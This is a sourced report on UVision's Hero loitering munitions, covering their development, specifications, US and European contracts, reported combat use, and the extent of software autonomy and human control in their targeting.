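# UVision's Hero loitering munitions: design, spread and autonomy in targeting

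## How the Hero munitions were developed and how a strike works, 2011 to 2020

Hero is a family of loitering munitions from the Israeli company UVision. A loitering munition is an expendable armed aircraft that waits over an area until its operator has a target, then flies into the target and explodes. The smallest Hero weighs about 3 kg and fits in a soldier's backpack, while the largest weigh more than 100 kg and are launched from a vehicle or a ship. All of them carry cameras and send video to an operator by radio. *HERO-30* (2022), a sales brochure from UVision's German partner Rheinmetall, states that the smallest model always keeps a "Man-In-The-Loop", meaning that a person must authorise every attack. How much that person decides depends on what the software does at each stage of a strike.

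A conventional guided missile needs a target before launch, either a position that someone has passed to the crew or an object the crew can already see. A loitering munition can be launched before anyone has found a target. In *IDF using UVision mini loitering munition*, a July 2020 report for the defence publisher Janes, Lappin quotes Avi Mizrachi, UVision's chief executive at the time, who says this saves time because the soldier who sees the target also strikes it, so nobody has to "punch in 10 co-ordinate digits" and send them onwards.

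A reusable drone also circles and films, but it returns afterwards, and any weapon it carries is a separate bomb or missile. A Hero's warhead is inside the aircraft, so a completed attack destroys both. Itzik Huber, a UVision executive, told CTech, an Israeli technology news site, that this type of weapon combines two older capabilities: identifying and prioritising a target, and attacking it. An operator can sometimes recover an unused Hero by parachute, so the distinction from reusable drones is not absolute.

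### From the Wasp to the Hero family

According to CTech, UVision was founded in 2011. That June, it showed the Wasp, a small reconnaissance aircraft launched from a tube, at the Paris Air Show. According to Defense Update's *Missile or UAV?* (2011), the Wasp weighed about 3 kg with its tube, had a body 70 cm long and 8 cm across, and unfolded two sets of cross-shaped wings. It could dash at over 100 knots (185 km/h), slow to under 60 knots, and work up to 5 km from its operator. Its daytime camera weighed 115 g, and the aircraft could carry up to 1 kg, so it had room for a heavier payload.

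The Blade Arrow, the larger of UVision's two early designs, is older than the company. UVision unveiled it in February 2012, but *Blade Arrow Precision Attack Munition on show at Singapore Airshow* (sUAS News, 2012) dates its first demonstration to five years earlier, about 2007. Its operator, in a ground control shelter, could already break off an attack in real time. In April 2013 UVision announced modernised versions of the Blade Arrow and the smaller Wasp under new names, in a company release that AviationPros published as *UVision to Introduce Unified Control Architecture for Hero Family of UAS* (2013). The Wasp, still for reconnaissance only, became the Hero-30, and the Blade Arrow became the Hero-400, a 40 kg munition with a gasoline engine and an 8 kg warhead.

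In Madan's *Loitering UAVs are Precision-Guided Missiles* (2015), an interview from shortly before that year's Paris show, UVision's chief executive, Yair Dubester, said that the company had decided after a change of ownership to concentrate on loitering munitions, and he pointed to American use of small ones in Afghanistan. The chairman, Yair Naveh, a former deputy chief of staff of the Israeli military, said that fighters are hard to tell from bystanders in crowded areas, and that a loitering munition lets the operator delay the decision to attack until the weapon is close. This is a serious argument for loitering munitions, though it assumes that the operator has a clear picture and enough time to act on it.

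In Paris in June 2015, UVision showed six models: the Hero-30, 70, 120, 250, 400 and 900. The Hero-30 now had a half-kilogram warhead. AIN's *UVision's Heros Loiter for Attacks* (2015) describes electric motors and cross-shaped folding wings on the three small models, and gasoline engines on the three large ones. Two years later UVision used the small models' layout for a larger aircraft, the Hero-400EC, which had an electric motor, cross-shaped wings and a 10 kg warhead (Peck, *UVision unveils extended-range loitering munition*, 2017). It could fly for two hours, compared with four for the gasoline Hero-400, but UVision stressed that it loitered silently. By July 2020 the company had announced that Israeli forces had used the Hero-30 in combat.

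### Three models and their conflicting figures

The table gives figures from three dates. The 2015 figures come from Air Recognition's *UVision unveils comprehensive range of new smart loitering systems, the Hero family* (2015), and the 2024 figures come from Rheinmetall's *HERO Loitering Munitions* (2024). The 2025 figures come from three single-model Rheinmetall brochures from October of that year: *HERO 30* (2025), *HERO 120* (2025) and *HERO 400* (2025). All the figures originate with UVision or its partner, Rheinmetall.

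| | Hero-30 | Hero-120 | Hero-400 (400EC in 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 kg (2015); 7.8 kg with canister (2024); 7.8 kg (2025) | 12.5 kg (2015); 18 kg with canister (2024); 24 kg (2025) | 40 kg (2015); 50 kg (2024); 110 kg (2025) |
| Warhead | 0.5 kg (2015, 2024, 2025) | 3.5 kg (2015); 4.5 kg (2024, 2025) | 8 kg (2015); 10 kg (2024, 2025) |
| Range | 5–40 km (2015); over 15 km (2024); up to 10 km (2025) | 40–60 km (2015); over 60 km (2024); up to 60 km (2025) | 150 km (2015); over 120 km (2024); up to 150 km (2025) |
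| Endurance | 30 min (2015, 2024, 2025) | 60 min (2015, 2024, 2025) | 4 h (2015); 2 h (2024, 2025) |
| Propulsion | Electric (2015, 2024) | Electric (2015, 2024) | Gasoline (2015); electric (2024) |
| Intended targets | People and light vehicles (2025) | Tanks, other vehicles, fortifications (2024) | Tanks, fortifications, air defences and other high-value targets (2024) |

UVision has since added the 9 kg Hero-90. Israel Defense's *UVision Expanding Loitering Munition Portfolio* reported it from the 2023 Paris Air Show, along with the Hero-900 and Hero-1250. The Hero-900 has a 30 kg warhead and a range of more than 150 km, and the Hero-1250 has a 50 kg warhead and a range of more than 200 km.

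Most of the variation in the reported range seems to come from the radio. In 2020, Lappin listed three communication systems for the Hero-30, which reach 5, 10 and 40 km when nothing blocks the signal, so the figures of 10 and 40 km can both be right. Two nearly identical brochures also differ. UVision's *HERO 30* (2025), dated May, gives a range of up to 20 km, while Rheinmetall's October text gives up to 10 km.

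The Hero-120's datalink, the two-way radio connection that carries video and commands, has a maximum range of 40 km according to *PALM Hero-120*, a specification from UVision's Indian partner, AVision. Hughes (2019), in *UVision unveils new HERO developments*, reported up to 80 km. The battery does not appear to limit the range, because an hour's flight at 90 km/h, the lowest stated cruising speed, would cover 90 km. DefenceTalk likewise ties the Hero-400EC's range to its datalink, and puts it between 40 and 150 km.

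The weights are harder to reconcile. Hughes gave 12 kg for the Hero-120 "missile only", and Rheinmetall gives 18 kg with the launch canister, which accounts for the difference. No similar explanation fits the 24 kg in UVision's *HERO 120* (2025), from May of that year. UVision's *HERO 120* (2024), from eight months earlier, gave 14.5 kg with the same range and endurance.

The Hero-400's listed weight rose more over the same months, from 50 kg in UVision's *HERO 400* (2024) to 110 kg in UVision's *HERO 400* (2025), while its listed range and endurance again stayed the same. The 110 kg may include the munition's share of the launcher, because AVision's *PALM Hero-400EC* lists the munition alone at 40 kg and a launcher loaded with six at 650 kg, or about 108 kg per munition. It could also be a copying error, since Rheinmetall listed the Hero-900 at 110 kg in 2024.

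### A strike from launch to impact

The crew of a small Hero needs a munition in its canister, a datalink terminal and a hand-held control unit. Compressed air pushes the munition out of the tube, and its wings unfold in the air. The launch makes no smoke or fire that could give away the crew's position, and Mizrachi told Lappin that special forces like the weapon for that reason.

The munition then flies itself to the search area. UVision advertises "automated flight to target areas", according to *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023), a survey of 24 such weapons based on open sources. For the Hero-120, Hughes lists satellite positioning and an inertial system, which works out position from the aircraft's own movements. The munition travels fast and slows down on arrival. Rheinmetall gives the Hero-30 a cruising speed of 90 to 185 km/h and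 an operating height of 180 to 500 m.

Once the munition is over the area, the operator searches for targets with its electro-optical/infrared (EO/IR) seeker, which consists of day and thermal cameras in the nose. The cameras sit on a gimbal, a motorised mount that holds the view steady while the aircraft turns. When a target appears, the operator selects it on the screen. The operator can instead enter GPS coordinates in advance, a method Watts and Bode associate with stationary targets. The human then chooses the target earlier, when the munition's camera may not yet have shown it.

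UVision's *About Loitering Munitions* describes a handover in which one team identifies the target and launches the munition, then passes control to another team, which decides whether to continue or abort the attack.

The operator locks on to a target on the screen, and tracking software then keeps the munition pointed at it during the dive, even if it moves. Rheinmetall says the dive can come from any angle up to vertical, and UVision's *HERO 120* (October 2025) advertises a near-vertical dive through a tank's roof. The fuse can be set to detonate on contact, close to the target, or after a short delay. UVision claims a circular error probable of less than a metre, which means at least half of all shots should land within a metre of the aim point.

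The cross-shaped wings are most useful in the dive. An ordinary aeroplane's wings produce lift in one main direction, so the aeroplane has to roll before it can turn sharply, which takes time and disturbs the view from the nose. Cross-shaped wings can produce lift upwards, downwards or sideways, so the munition can change its path in any direction without a large roll. This helps against a moving target or one between buildings. UVision likewise claims that the layout keeps the operator's "eyes-on-target". The extra wing surfaces also add drag in level flight, which may be why the long-range models of 2015 lacked them.

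Until shortly before impact, the operator can correct the aim or order a wave-off, which calls off the attack and sends the munition back to loitering. The operator can then choose another target, return to the same one later, or end the mission. Rheinmetall's *HERO-400EC* (2022) describes ending the mission with a parachute landing, with the warhead made safe, and by October 2025 Rheinmetall also offered this on the smaller Hero-30. Earlier aircraft may have been unable to carry both a parachute and a warhead, since an undated FlightGlobal report describes Heros carrying a parachute in place of the warhead on surveillance flights.

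The munition's speed limits how late an operator can wave it off. Lappin gives the Hero-30 a top speed of 185 km/h, or about 51 m/s. At that speed, the last kilometre takes roughly 20 seconds. In that time the operator has to notice a change, such as a passer-by walking into view, decide what to do and send the command while the munition still has enough height to pull up.

Twenty seconds is probably an overestimate. Rheinmetall lists a "very high attack speed" separately from the cruising speed, so the dive may be faster than 185 km/h. A steep dive also takes less time. At 51 m/s, a vertical dive takes about ten seconds from 500 m and less than four from 180 m. The maker and its partner claim that the operator can abort "seconds before impact", but if jamming cuts the datalink during the dive, the abort order cannot reach the munition.

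### Following an object and recognising one

Lock-on sounds like recognition, but the software can do it without any notion of what the object is. Suppose the operator marks a lorry on the screen. In the simplest kind of video tracker, the software stores the small patch of picture around the mark, T. When the next frame, I, arrives a fraction of a second later, the software lays the patch over many nearby positions and scores each by how badly the brightness values disagree:

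D(u, v) = Σ [I(x + u, y + v) − T(x, y)]²

Here u and v are the sideways and vertical shift, and the sum runs over every pixel (x, y) in the patch. The shift with the smallest D gives the lorry's new position. The software updates the patch because the lorry grows and turns in the picture as the munition approaches. It also measures how far the lorry is from the centre of the frame, uses that distance to correct the gimbal and the steering, and repeats the process with the next frame. UVision's and Rheinmetall's brochures mention "advanced image processing" without describing the method. A modern tracker may well compare learned features instead of brightness, but both methods start from the operator's mark.

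Such a tracker would follow a school bus just as it would a tank, because the operator identifies the target and the tracker does not classify objects. It can lose the target behind smoke or a wall, or switch to a similar vehicle driving alongside, but it cannot mistake a bus for a tank.

Automatic target recognition software searches the whole image without anyone first marking a target. It usually uses a model trained on many labelled images, and it reports each object it finds with a category, such as tank or lorry, and a degree of confidence. Its typical errors are false alarms, missed objects and wrong labels. A person may still make the final choice, but from the objects the software has reported.

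UVision's aircraft have had tracking from the beginning, with automatic trackers on both the Wasp of 2011 and the Blade Arrow. UVision later tested the Hero-400EC's lock-on against a moving vehicle and a human target in southern Israel, and FlightGlobal's *UVision trials extended-range Hero* reported the company's claim that the trial had "proved" the capability. In Rheinmetall's October 2025 brochure on the Hero-120, the operator locks on to the target, and target recognition is a separate, optional capability of what the company calls an "AI tracker".

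## Sales, foreign production and combat use, 2015 to 2026

UVision's largest deal, a contract with the US Army, is also for the Hero-120. The company had earlier tried to sell the smaller Hero-30 to American forces. In 2016 the Army was preparing to buy a small loitering munition for infantry, a requirement that Defense Daily traced to January 2011. Soldiers in Afghanistan already had an American weapon of this kind, AeroVironment's Switchblade, and the Army now wanted a better day camera and an infrared one for night use. On 27 May 2016 the American missile maker Raytheon announced that it would adapt the Hero-30 to the Army's requirements, according to Shephard Media's *Raytheon, UVision to modify Hero-30*.

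Under the agreement, UVision would supply the aircraft and its controller, and Raytheon would add a secure datalink and a warhead that the Army Fuse Board had approved. J.R. Smith, a Raytheon director, told Defense Daily that with those parts chosen the weapon "could be out in the field pretty soon". He also argued that troops facing a sniper did not need a Javelin anti-tank missile, which cost more than $50,000. The aircraft could stay Israeli, but the Army evidently wanted its own approval of the warhead and its own security for the operator's command link.

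### The Marine Corps and special operations contracts

Five years later the US Marine Corps chose the Hero-120 for Organic Precision Fires-Mounted, a programme to launch loitering munitions from vehicles. Hughes, in *Hero-120 loitering munition selected for USMC OPF-M system requirement*, dates the search to January 2019, when the Marines asked industry for a weapon that could strike beyond the 7 km range of an infantry battalion's existing weapons, and as far as 100 km. UVision signed the contract in mid-June 2021 with Mistral, its business development partner in the United States. UVision agreed to supply an undisclosed number of munitions over several years, and to fit an eight-cell launcher to a light armoured vehicle, a four-wheeled tactical vehicle and an uncrewed boat. The Marines had given up their tanks in 2020 and needed other ways to destroy armour.

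In March 2024 General Christopher Mahoney, the Marines' assistant commandant, said that the programme had "been a challenge, both from a technical standpoint, and from a performance standpoint". Defense One's *Marines see progress with drones, despite flat budgets* (2024), which carried the interview, does not specify whether the munition, the launcher or the vehicle was at fault. By contrast, Mahoney said that a separate programme for infantry squads was "performing very, very well".

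Since then, the mounted version has been absent from the Marines' published plans. *USMC Ground Combat/Supporting Arms Systems*, HigherGov's summary of the 2026 budget request, describes work only on a light munition for troops on foot. *Marines to Make Weapon Integration a Priority* (Heckmann, 2026) reports two current versions, light and medium. AeroVironment, Anduril and Teledyne FLIR won the contracts for the light version. The medium version is an anti-armour weapon that two Marines can carry, and the service plans to award contracts for it in fiscal year 2028.

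The mounted programme seems to have lapsed, although neither source reports a cancellation. "OPF-M" once meant that programme, but the U.S. Marine Corps' *Portfolio Acquisition Executive Marine Corps seeks information on Organic Precision Fires* uses it for the new medium programme, so a recent mention of OPF-M may not refer to the Hero-120.

On 17 May 2024, US Special Operations Command awarded Mistral a five-year contract for the Ground Organic Loitering Aerial Munition II, according to the award notice in SAM Daily's *GOLAM II* (2024). UVision and Mistral announced the contract that June and named the munition as the Hero-120SF, in a release that EDR Magazine published as *U.S. Government Secures $73 Million Contract with UVision and Mistral* (2024). Besides munitions, spares and training, the contract covers "conversion" from the Marines' mounted system to the command's own medium-range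 one. That could mean modifying munitions already built for the Marines, or only adapting the design.

The contract is worth at most $73.55 million, and the command guaranteed only $5,000 in orders. HigherGov's *H9240324D0003*, a page of federal procurement records, shows $45.4 million committed by June 2025, or 62% of the maximum. The command placed another order, worth up to $920,120, in January 2026 (HigherGov, 2026).

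### The Army's $982 million ceiling

The Army contract works the same way on a larger scale. The Army awarded it to Mistral on 29 September 2025, and the companies announced it in early October. The Army can spend up to $982 million under the contract but is not obliged to spend that much. EnvZone's *Mistral Secures Hybrid $982 Million Contract for Lethal Unmanned Systems* (2025) reproduces the award notice, under which the Army sets funding and work locations with each order until September 2030.

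The Army committed $190.8 million in September 2025 for complete munitions, fire control units, training, engineering work and spare parts, according to HigherGov's *W91CRB25DA009-W91CRB26FA027* (2025). In August 2026 it ordered more munitions and equipment for over $50 million, as the companies announced in Soldier Systems' *Mistral Inc and Uvision Receive an Additional Order* (2026). These orders total about $241 million, a quarter of the ceiling, and are a better measure of the money involved.

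Press reports sometimes treat the ceiling as a completed sale. Globes' *Aaron Frenkel's suicide drone co UVision plans Nasdaq IPO*, from June 2026, describes a deal to supply the US Army "for $982 million". The same article puts UVision's order backlog at about $370 million, which is hard to reconcile with a firm order of that size signed eight months earlier. The difference matters commercially because UVision was preparing to list on Nasdaq at a valuation of $3.5 billion to $4 billion. CTech's *UVision wins additional $50 million-plus U.S. Army order*, which correctly gives the value as "up to" $982 million, names the Army contract as one of the main assets UVision highlighted to investors.

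The Army awarded the contract without competition, under a legal exception for the public interest. Special Operations Command had justified its own uncompeted award by saying that only one company could supply what it needed. The Army would have had difficulty making that argument, because it was already buying from a competitor, AeroVironment. AeroVironment has held a $990 million contract under the same programme, Lethal Unmanned Systems, since August 2024, and received a $51 million order for its larger Switchblade 600 three weeks after UVision and Mistral announced theirs (AeroVironment, 2026).

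UVision has also pursued LASSO, a related Army programme for infantry brigades. In October 2023 Itzik Huber told Janes that the Hero-120 was in the programme's first round of purchases. He thought the lighter Hero-90 would suit a soldier on foot better, and planned to offer both. According to a company fact sheet that Janes cites, the operator can abort a Hero-90 attack up to three seconds before impact.

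Mistral expected to start delivering the Hero-120 under the new contract in early 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Mistral, UVision Nab $982 Million Army Deal To Deliver HERO 120*. In August 2026, *US Army's LUS programme advances as HERO 120 clears test* (Singsit, 2026) reported that the munition had completed its first lot acceptance tests. In these tests, the maker fires samples from a production batch before the customer accepts the rest, so deliveries may have begun later than planned.

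CTech reports that the munitions completed every required mission, but does not give the number of flights or the test conditions. Passing the tests is good evidence that the factory can build the weapon to the Army's specification, but it would be evidence of performance under jamming only if the tests included jamming.

### Who builds the Hero in the United States

UVision founded an American subsidiary, UVision USA, in early 2019 and owns all of it. According to UVision, the subsidiary opened a plant in Stafford, Virginia, in October 2022. Shephard Media's *AUSA 2022* (2022) puts the plant's floor area at about 2,320 square metres and reports that Avi Mizrachi, then chief executive, said growing demand had led the company to bring the opening forward. But a year later, Huber told Janes that American production of the Hero-120 would start only in November 2023.

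In March 2024 UVision's subsidiary agreed with SAIC, a large American defence contractor, to make the Hero-120 at a further site in Charleston, South Carolina. The companies' release, *UVision USA and SAIC to Collaborate on Loitering Munitions* (Joint Forces News, 2024), gives the aim as a "fully independent domestic supply chain".

Accounts differ on where the special operations munitions are made. The companies' June 2024 release, as it appears in MilitaryLeak's *UVision and Mistral Awarded US Government Contract to Supply Hero-120SF Loitering Munitions* (2024), places production at the subsidiary's Virginia facilities. Egozi, in *UVision's HERO Loitering Munitions Training in Europe Underscores Global Demand*, places it in South Carolina and adds that American production lets the sale qualify as a domestic transaction. Both could be right if UVision moved the work or split it. Federal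 records list Bethesda, Maryland, as the place of performance, probably because Mistral, which holds the contract, is based there.

As the Army's prime contractor, Mistral is responsible for the whole delivery. Army Technology lists Mistral's tasks as system integration, programme management, long-term support and management of the "lethality package". That phrase probably means the warhead and its fuse, which Raytheon would have replaced in 2016. If so, an American company is again in charge of that part. UVision remains the design authority, so it controls the design and approves changes to it.

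According to Globes' *UVision wins US Army follow-on suicide drone order* (2026), UVision works through Mistral, despite having a subsidiary of its own, because Mistral specialises in integrating defence systems in the United States.

None of the American announcements mentions a licence, which would give an American manufacturer the right to build Heros by itself. The announcements describe UVision's subsidiary and a contractor making the munition, Mistral selling it to the government, and UVision keeping control of the design. The agreement with SAIC may still include licence terms that the companies did not announce.

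### Rheinmetall, Sardinia and Munich

In Europe UVision relies on a much larger partner, Rheinmetall. The companies signed an agreement on 11 October 2021, which Rheinmetall announced the following January. According to Janes, Rheinmetall would first market the Hero in Europe, and the two companies would then develop versions jointly, with a joint venture as a medium-term aim. They also planned to fit Heros to Rheinmetall's Lynx and Fuchs armoured vehicles.

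Valpolini describes UVision as one of the few companies, perhaps the only one, that deals solely in loitering munitions, in *Rheinmetall and UVision team to propose HERO Loitering Munitions*. Rheinmetall could offer it factories, existing customers and experience with explosives. Company officials told Janes (2022) that Rheinmetall's Italian subsidiary, RWM Italia, had taken on developing new warheads and qualifying the weapon to EU and NATO standards.

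RWM Italia now makes the Hero-30, Hero-120 and Hero-400 at two sites in Sardinia. Workers at Musei assemble and test the electronics and other inert parts. The Domusnovas plant makes the warheads and fits them to the munitions, according to the Rheinmetall statement quoted in L'Unione Sarda's *RWM begins production of combat drones in Sardinia*. Rheinmetall said it had a backlog of more than €200 million in Hero orders for eight European countries inside and outside NATO. A spokesperson told Janes that contracts prevented the company from naming the countries.

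Hungary is an exception to this secrecy. In 2023 it awarded Rheinmetall and UVision what Defence Industry Europe calls a major contract. In November 2025 Rheinmetall announced that a NATO customer, which it did not name, had ordered several hundred Heros with new anti-tank warheads, for delivery from early 2026 to the end of that year. EDR Magazine's *Rheinmetall supplies NATO customer a significant number of HERO Loitering Munitions* (2025) puts the order's value in the low hundreds of millions of euros.

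If the customer ordered 500 systems for €100 million, each cost about €200,000, including any launch equipment and support in the contracts. This is a rough guess from these figures, and the true price could easily be half or double that. Even so, it suggests that the larger Heros are far from the cheap alternative to a Javelin that Raytheon wanted the Hero-30 to be.

On 26 March 2026 UVision announced its newest European venture, UVision Europe, a wholly owned subsidiary in Munich that does not depend on Rheinmetall. The subsidiary has leased a building of 15,000 square metres and aims to be fully active in the first quarter of 2027, according to *UVision goes European* (Massa, 2026), which is based partly on an interview with its chief executive, Roman Didenco. UVision Europe will handle final integration, engineering support and training, and will develop products whose intellectual property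 is German.

The German intellectual property is meant to give access to European money. Massa points to two EU schemes: the European Defence Fund, which pays for research and development, and SAFE, which offers up to €150 billion in loans for joint purchases. Both favour companies based in Europe that can change their designs without interference from outside Europe.

Massa thinks the Munich company, UVision Europe, was built to meet these conditions. But he also says the Defence Fund requires EU-based entities to control the contractor, and an Israeli company owns all of UVision Europe. A German address and German patents would not be enough to meet that requirement, so the subsidiary may need an exemption, a European co-owner or a different reading of the rule.

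### Buyers elsewhere, named and unnamed

UVision is also a partner in AVision, a joint venture that makes munitions in India for the Indian Army, according to CTech's *UVision poised for multi-billion dollar Nasdaq IPO amid loitering munitions boom*. CTech links the venture to the Indian government's policy of defence independence but gives no order size. Mizrachi mentioned a new contract with an unnamed Latin American country in October 2022.

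Egozi describes another unnamed customer, a "leading European defence customer" that bought the Hero-30, Hero-120 and Hero-400. It trained dozens of operators and its own instructors, and fired a "substantial number" of munitions with a "very high success rate", though Egozi gives no figures for the number fired or the success rate. *Israel's loitering munition waits to strike, now with a NATO connection* (Israel National News, September 2026) reported that UVision would add software from the Estonian company LendurAI to munitions for an undisclosed NATO member.

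| Buyer | What the reports state | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **Named** | | |
| Israel | Hero-30, in service by July 2020 | Lappin |
| United States | Hero-120 for the Marines (2021), special operations forces (2024) and the Army (2025) | Hughes; HigherGov; EnvZone |
| Hungary | Contract with Rheinmetall and UVision | Defence Industry Europe |
| India | Local production for the Indian Army | CTech |
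| **Unnamed** | | |
| A Latin American country | Contract by October 2022 | Shephard Media |
| Eight European countries | Backlog above €200 million | Janes |
| A NATO customer | Several hundred systems, ordered in 2025 | EDR Magazine |
| A European customer | Hero-30, Hero-120 and Hero-400 | Egozi |
| A NATO member | Munitions with LendurAI software | Israel National News |

The unnamed entries probably overlap, so adding up the rows would overstate the number of buyers. The NATO customer of 2025 and the European customer that trained its own instructors could each be one of the eight countries. Globes gives a much higher total, with sales to "over 30 armies and countries", but does not list them. That wording could count several services of one country separately, such as the Marines and the Army.

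### Reports of combat use

In 2016 Ozri Baron, UVision's vice president for sales and marketing, told Defense Daily that the Israeli military had already armed a Hero-30. On 13 July 2020 the company announced that Israeli forces had bought the weapon and used it successfully in combat.

Lappin reported the announcement, as did Shephard Media's *Hero-30 enters service in Israel*. Both reports rely on UVision's statement, so they amount to one source. Neither gives the date, place or target of any strike, or mentions casualties.

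The claim is plausible, because Israel had bought the weapon and its forces were often in action. But it does not show whether the munition hit what its operator intended, how long the operator watched the target, or whether anyone has ever used the wave-off in combat. Those details would help most in judging UVision's claims about human control, and they could come from a dated video or an account from the unit involved.

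The evidence on Ukraine is thinner. In its October 2023 article on the Army's plans, Janes described the Hero-120 in passing as an anti-tank munition "being used in Ukraine". It did not name the user, the supplier or a target, or report the result. Janes specialises in military equipment, so the remark is stronger evidence than a sales brochure, but the article was built around an interview with a UVision executive, who may have been the source.

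Sales material is even vaguer. The text on the Hungarian contract in Defence Industry Europe calls the Hero family "operationally proven". That phrase does not show that anyone has fired a Hero-120 or a Hero-400 in war, because Israeli use of the Hero-30 alone would justify it.

CTech's article on the planned share listing says that the war in Ukraine, the war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, and Israel's wars with Hamas, Hezbollah and Iran demonstrated the advantages of loitering munitions. The statement concerns the whole class of weapon, and CTech lists the Israeli defence companies Israel Aerospace Industries, Elbit Systems and Rafael among UVision's competitors. A report that Israel used a loitering munition in Gaza, Lebanon or Iran therefore does not show that the weapon was a Hero unless wreckage, clear footage or an official statement ties the strike to that model.

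## From following a target to proposing one, 2015 to 2026

In the Hero family that UVision showed in 2015, a person had to specify every target, either by entering coordinates or by selecting it on the video. AINonline (2015) described a munition that either searches for an assigned target or waits for one to "pop up", but the operator still had to pick out the target on the screen. UVision has since announced software for nearly every step between launch and the final dive, though much of it is still in testing or exists only as an agreement between companies.

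### What the brochures mean by "autonomous"

Watts and Bode quote a UVision brochure claiming that the Hero-30 can "operate autonomously, semi-autonomously, or manually". *HERO-30 Manpack Portable Loitering Munition System*, the 2022 brochure that UVision produced with its German partner, Rheinmetall, states more narrowly that the munition can "loiter" autonomously or semi-autonomously but "requires manual control for the attack". On that wording, the software may fly the aircraft and keep it circling, but a person has to carry out the attack. Watts and Bode think the 2022 text clarifies the other brochure, which seems the natural reading.

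Later sales texts are less clear. The 2023 text on the Hungarian contract, in Defence Industry Europe, says the Hero has an "autonomous target engagement capability" and helps select high-value targets. A year later Rheinmetall promised a man in the loop "at all times". Rheinmetall's *HERO 30 Man-Portable Loitering Munition* (October 2025) listed a mode called "autonomous (man-in-the-loop)" and dropped the sentence about manual control.

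The companies do not define that mode. It probably means that the software does everything up to the attack, which a person then approves. Approving an attack involves less human control than carrying it out manually, so the change of wording could matter, but it may have been made only to shorten the brochure.

Watts and Bode's catalogue cannot settle the question, because it draws on the same kind of material. They compiled its 24 entries from manufacturers' brochures, press releases, news reports, older catalogues and social media posts. They did not use any of the weapons or watch tests, and they warn that public accounts of autonomy are often vague or contradictory. They also do not know which features armies have fielded, or under what rules of engagement.

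Watts and Bode's entry on the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, is a good reason to be cautious about relying on a manufacturer's wording. The manufacturer, STM, advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" until a UN panel suggested in 2021 that the weapon might have attacked people in Libya without immediate human supervision. STM's chief executive then said that the Kargu-2 could not launch fully autonomous attacks. Watts and Bode attribute the change in STM's language to the UN report and do not describe any change to the weapon.

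### Launching, planning and sharing out the work

In October 2024 UVision's American subsidiary announced a containerised launcher that can fire and manage several Hero-120s at once. The system uses automatic target recognition, according to EDR Magazine's *UVisionUSA unveils autonomous multi-launch Loitering Munition system at AUSA 2024* (2024). It takes in intelligence from other drones and command networks. UVision says it can respond to targets identified in advance and to ones that appear during the mission, and software can now be the first to suggest the latter.

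Ran Gozali, UVision's chief executive, said in the same release that the system could "autonomously decide the engagement of multiple targets". He may have meant only that software assigns approved targets to munitions. That reading fits his interview with the defence news site Zona Militar, in which he described planning a mission so that each munition attacks a different target "without the need for constant manual control".

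The release mentions that operators can abort a mission in flight, but not that they must approve each attack. A weapon that has an abort button but needs no approval will attack if the operator is distracted and does nothing.

UVision showed the 21-munition launcher in Washington that month. Roaten (2024) reported in *AUSA 2024* that the company was preparing to send it to Project Convergence, a US Army experiment, in early 2025. This is evidence that the hardware works, but not that any army has the system in service.

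UVision next turned to planning, agreeing in February 2025 to integrate software from the Israeli company Omnisys that works out how best to use the available munitions. *UVision plugs battle management capabilities in its HERO family* (Barone, 2025) lists target type and location among the software's inputs, so a person or another program has to supply the target. Shephard's *UVision and Omnisys team up to strengthen Hero’s capabilities* reports that the software calculates routes and passes them to UVision's control system. The article quotes UVision as saying that the joint system was in its "final stages of testing and trials".

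In September 2025 UVision announced a common operating system for different types of munition, including the small rotary-wing Viper. In an example from Defence Industries' *UVision Unveils AI-Based Common Operating System for Unified Loitering Munition Operations* (2025), the system assigns one munition to disrupt the enemy's electronic defences, another to find the target and a third to strike it. The software also advises commanders on how many munitions to send and which types.

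With the basic Hero, the operator searches and attacks through the same camera. If another aircraft finds the target before the attacking weapon arrives, the operator depends on the software to match the views from the two cameras.

A month later UVision USA signed a memorandum with Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company, on combining the Hero-120 with Aurora's software for cooperating aircraft. ASDNews' *Aurora Flight Sciences and Uvision USA Unite to Offer Advanced Launched Effects* reports an intention to build a product but no test yet.

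Target recognition was also moving into the munition. Rheinmetall's *HERO 400 Highly Lethal, Long-Range Loitering Munition System* (2025) lists automatic target recognition as an option, as does the Hero-120 brochure from the same month. It is unclear whether any customer has bought it.

### CORTEX and the redirected Hero-400

CORTEX, which UVision launched on 1 June 2026, combines these functions in one program. Its AI models merge data from cameras, radar, radio detectors, acoustic sensors and outside intelligence. They classify what they find, look for unusual behaviour and rank the threats. The program then recommends a response and coordinates the munitions. According to Defence Industries' *Uvision Launches CORTEX, an Active Battle Intelligence and Mission Management System* (2026), it also looks for threats "beyond the immediate mission scope", so it can suggest targets outside the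 munition's assigned task.

UVision demonstrated this at the Berlin air show that June, in a scenario Massa describes. A Hero-400 was on its way to an artillery position when a closer target, a column of tanks, appeared. CORTEX calculated how long the munition would take to reach each target and gave the operator the option to redirect it. The operator authorised the change with a double swipe on the screen.

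A munition flying at 100 km/h would reach guns 30 km away in 18 minutes and tanks 10 km away in six. A person could calculate this, but would first have to notice the tanks, know which munitions were in the air and work out which one to divert. The software does all of this in moments, which could matter a great deal to troops in the tanks' path.

By the time the operator swipes, however, the software has already classified the objects as tanks, ranked them above the guns and selected this munition. The operator can reject the proposal but needs a way to check it. Six minutes is plenty of time to study good video of the column, but extra time helps little if the screen shows only a tank symbol on a map. Massa does not specify which the operator saw, or whether CORTEX requires a second approval before the dive. The double swipe guards against an accidental touch, but an operator can make it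 without looking at the target.

UVision told Massa that CORTEX could technically operate more autonomously, but that its current configuration keeps a human in the loop for every attack, in line with European regulatory and ethical requirements. With the basic Hero, someone had to designate a target because the munition could not get one any other way. CORTEX can produce targets itself, so the requirement for approval is now a setting. There is no public information on whether a customer could change that setting or would need UVision to do it.

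The table compares the basic Hero arrangement to the CORTEX one. The Hero column is based on Janes, which lists automated flight and visual selection in the standard configuration, and on Watts and Bode. The CORTEX column is based on Massa and Defence Industries.

| Task | Basic Hero | Hero under CORTEX |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Software flies to an area the operator has set | Software flies the munition and can propose a new destination |
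| Search | Operator watches one munition's video | Software searches data from many sensors |
| Recognition | Operator | Software classifies and ranks; operator can check if the display allows it |
| Choice of munition | Operator or commander, before launch | Software recommends, including during flight; operator approves |
| Authorisation | Operator | Operator, in the current configuration |
| Final tracking | Software, after the operator locks on | Software, probably as before |

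Massa reports that undisclosed customers are already testing CORTEX and that UVision expects to begin deliveries in the first half of 2027. The right-hand column therefore describes a product in advanced testing, unlike the weapons in the left-hand column, which armies already own.

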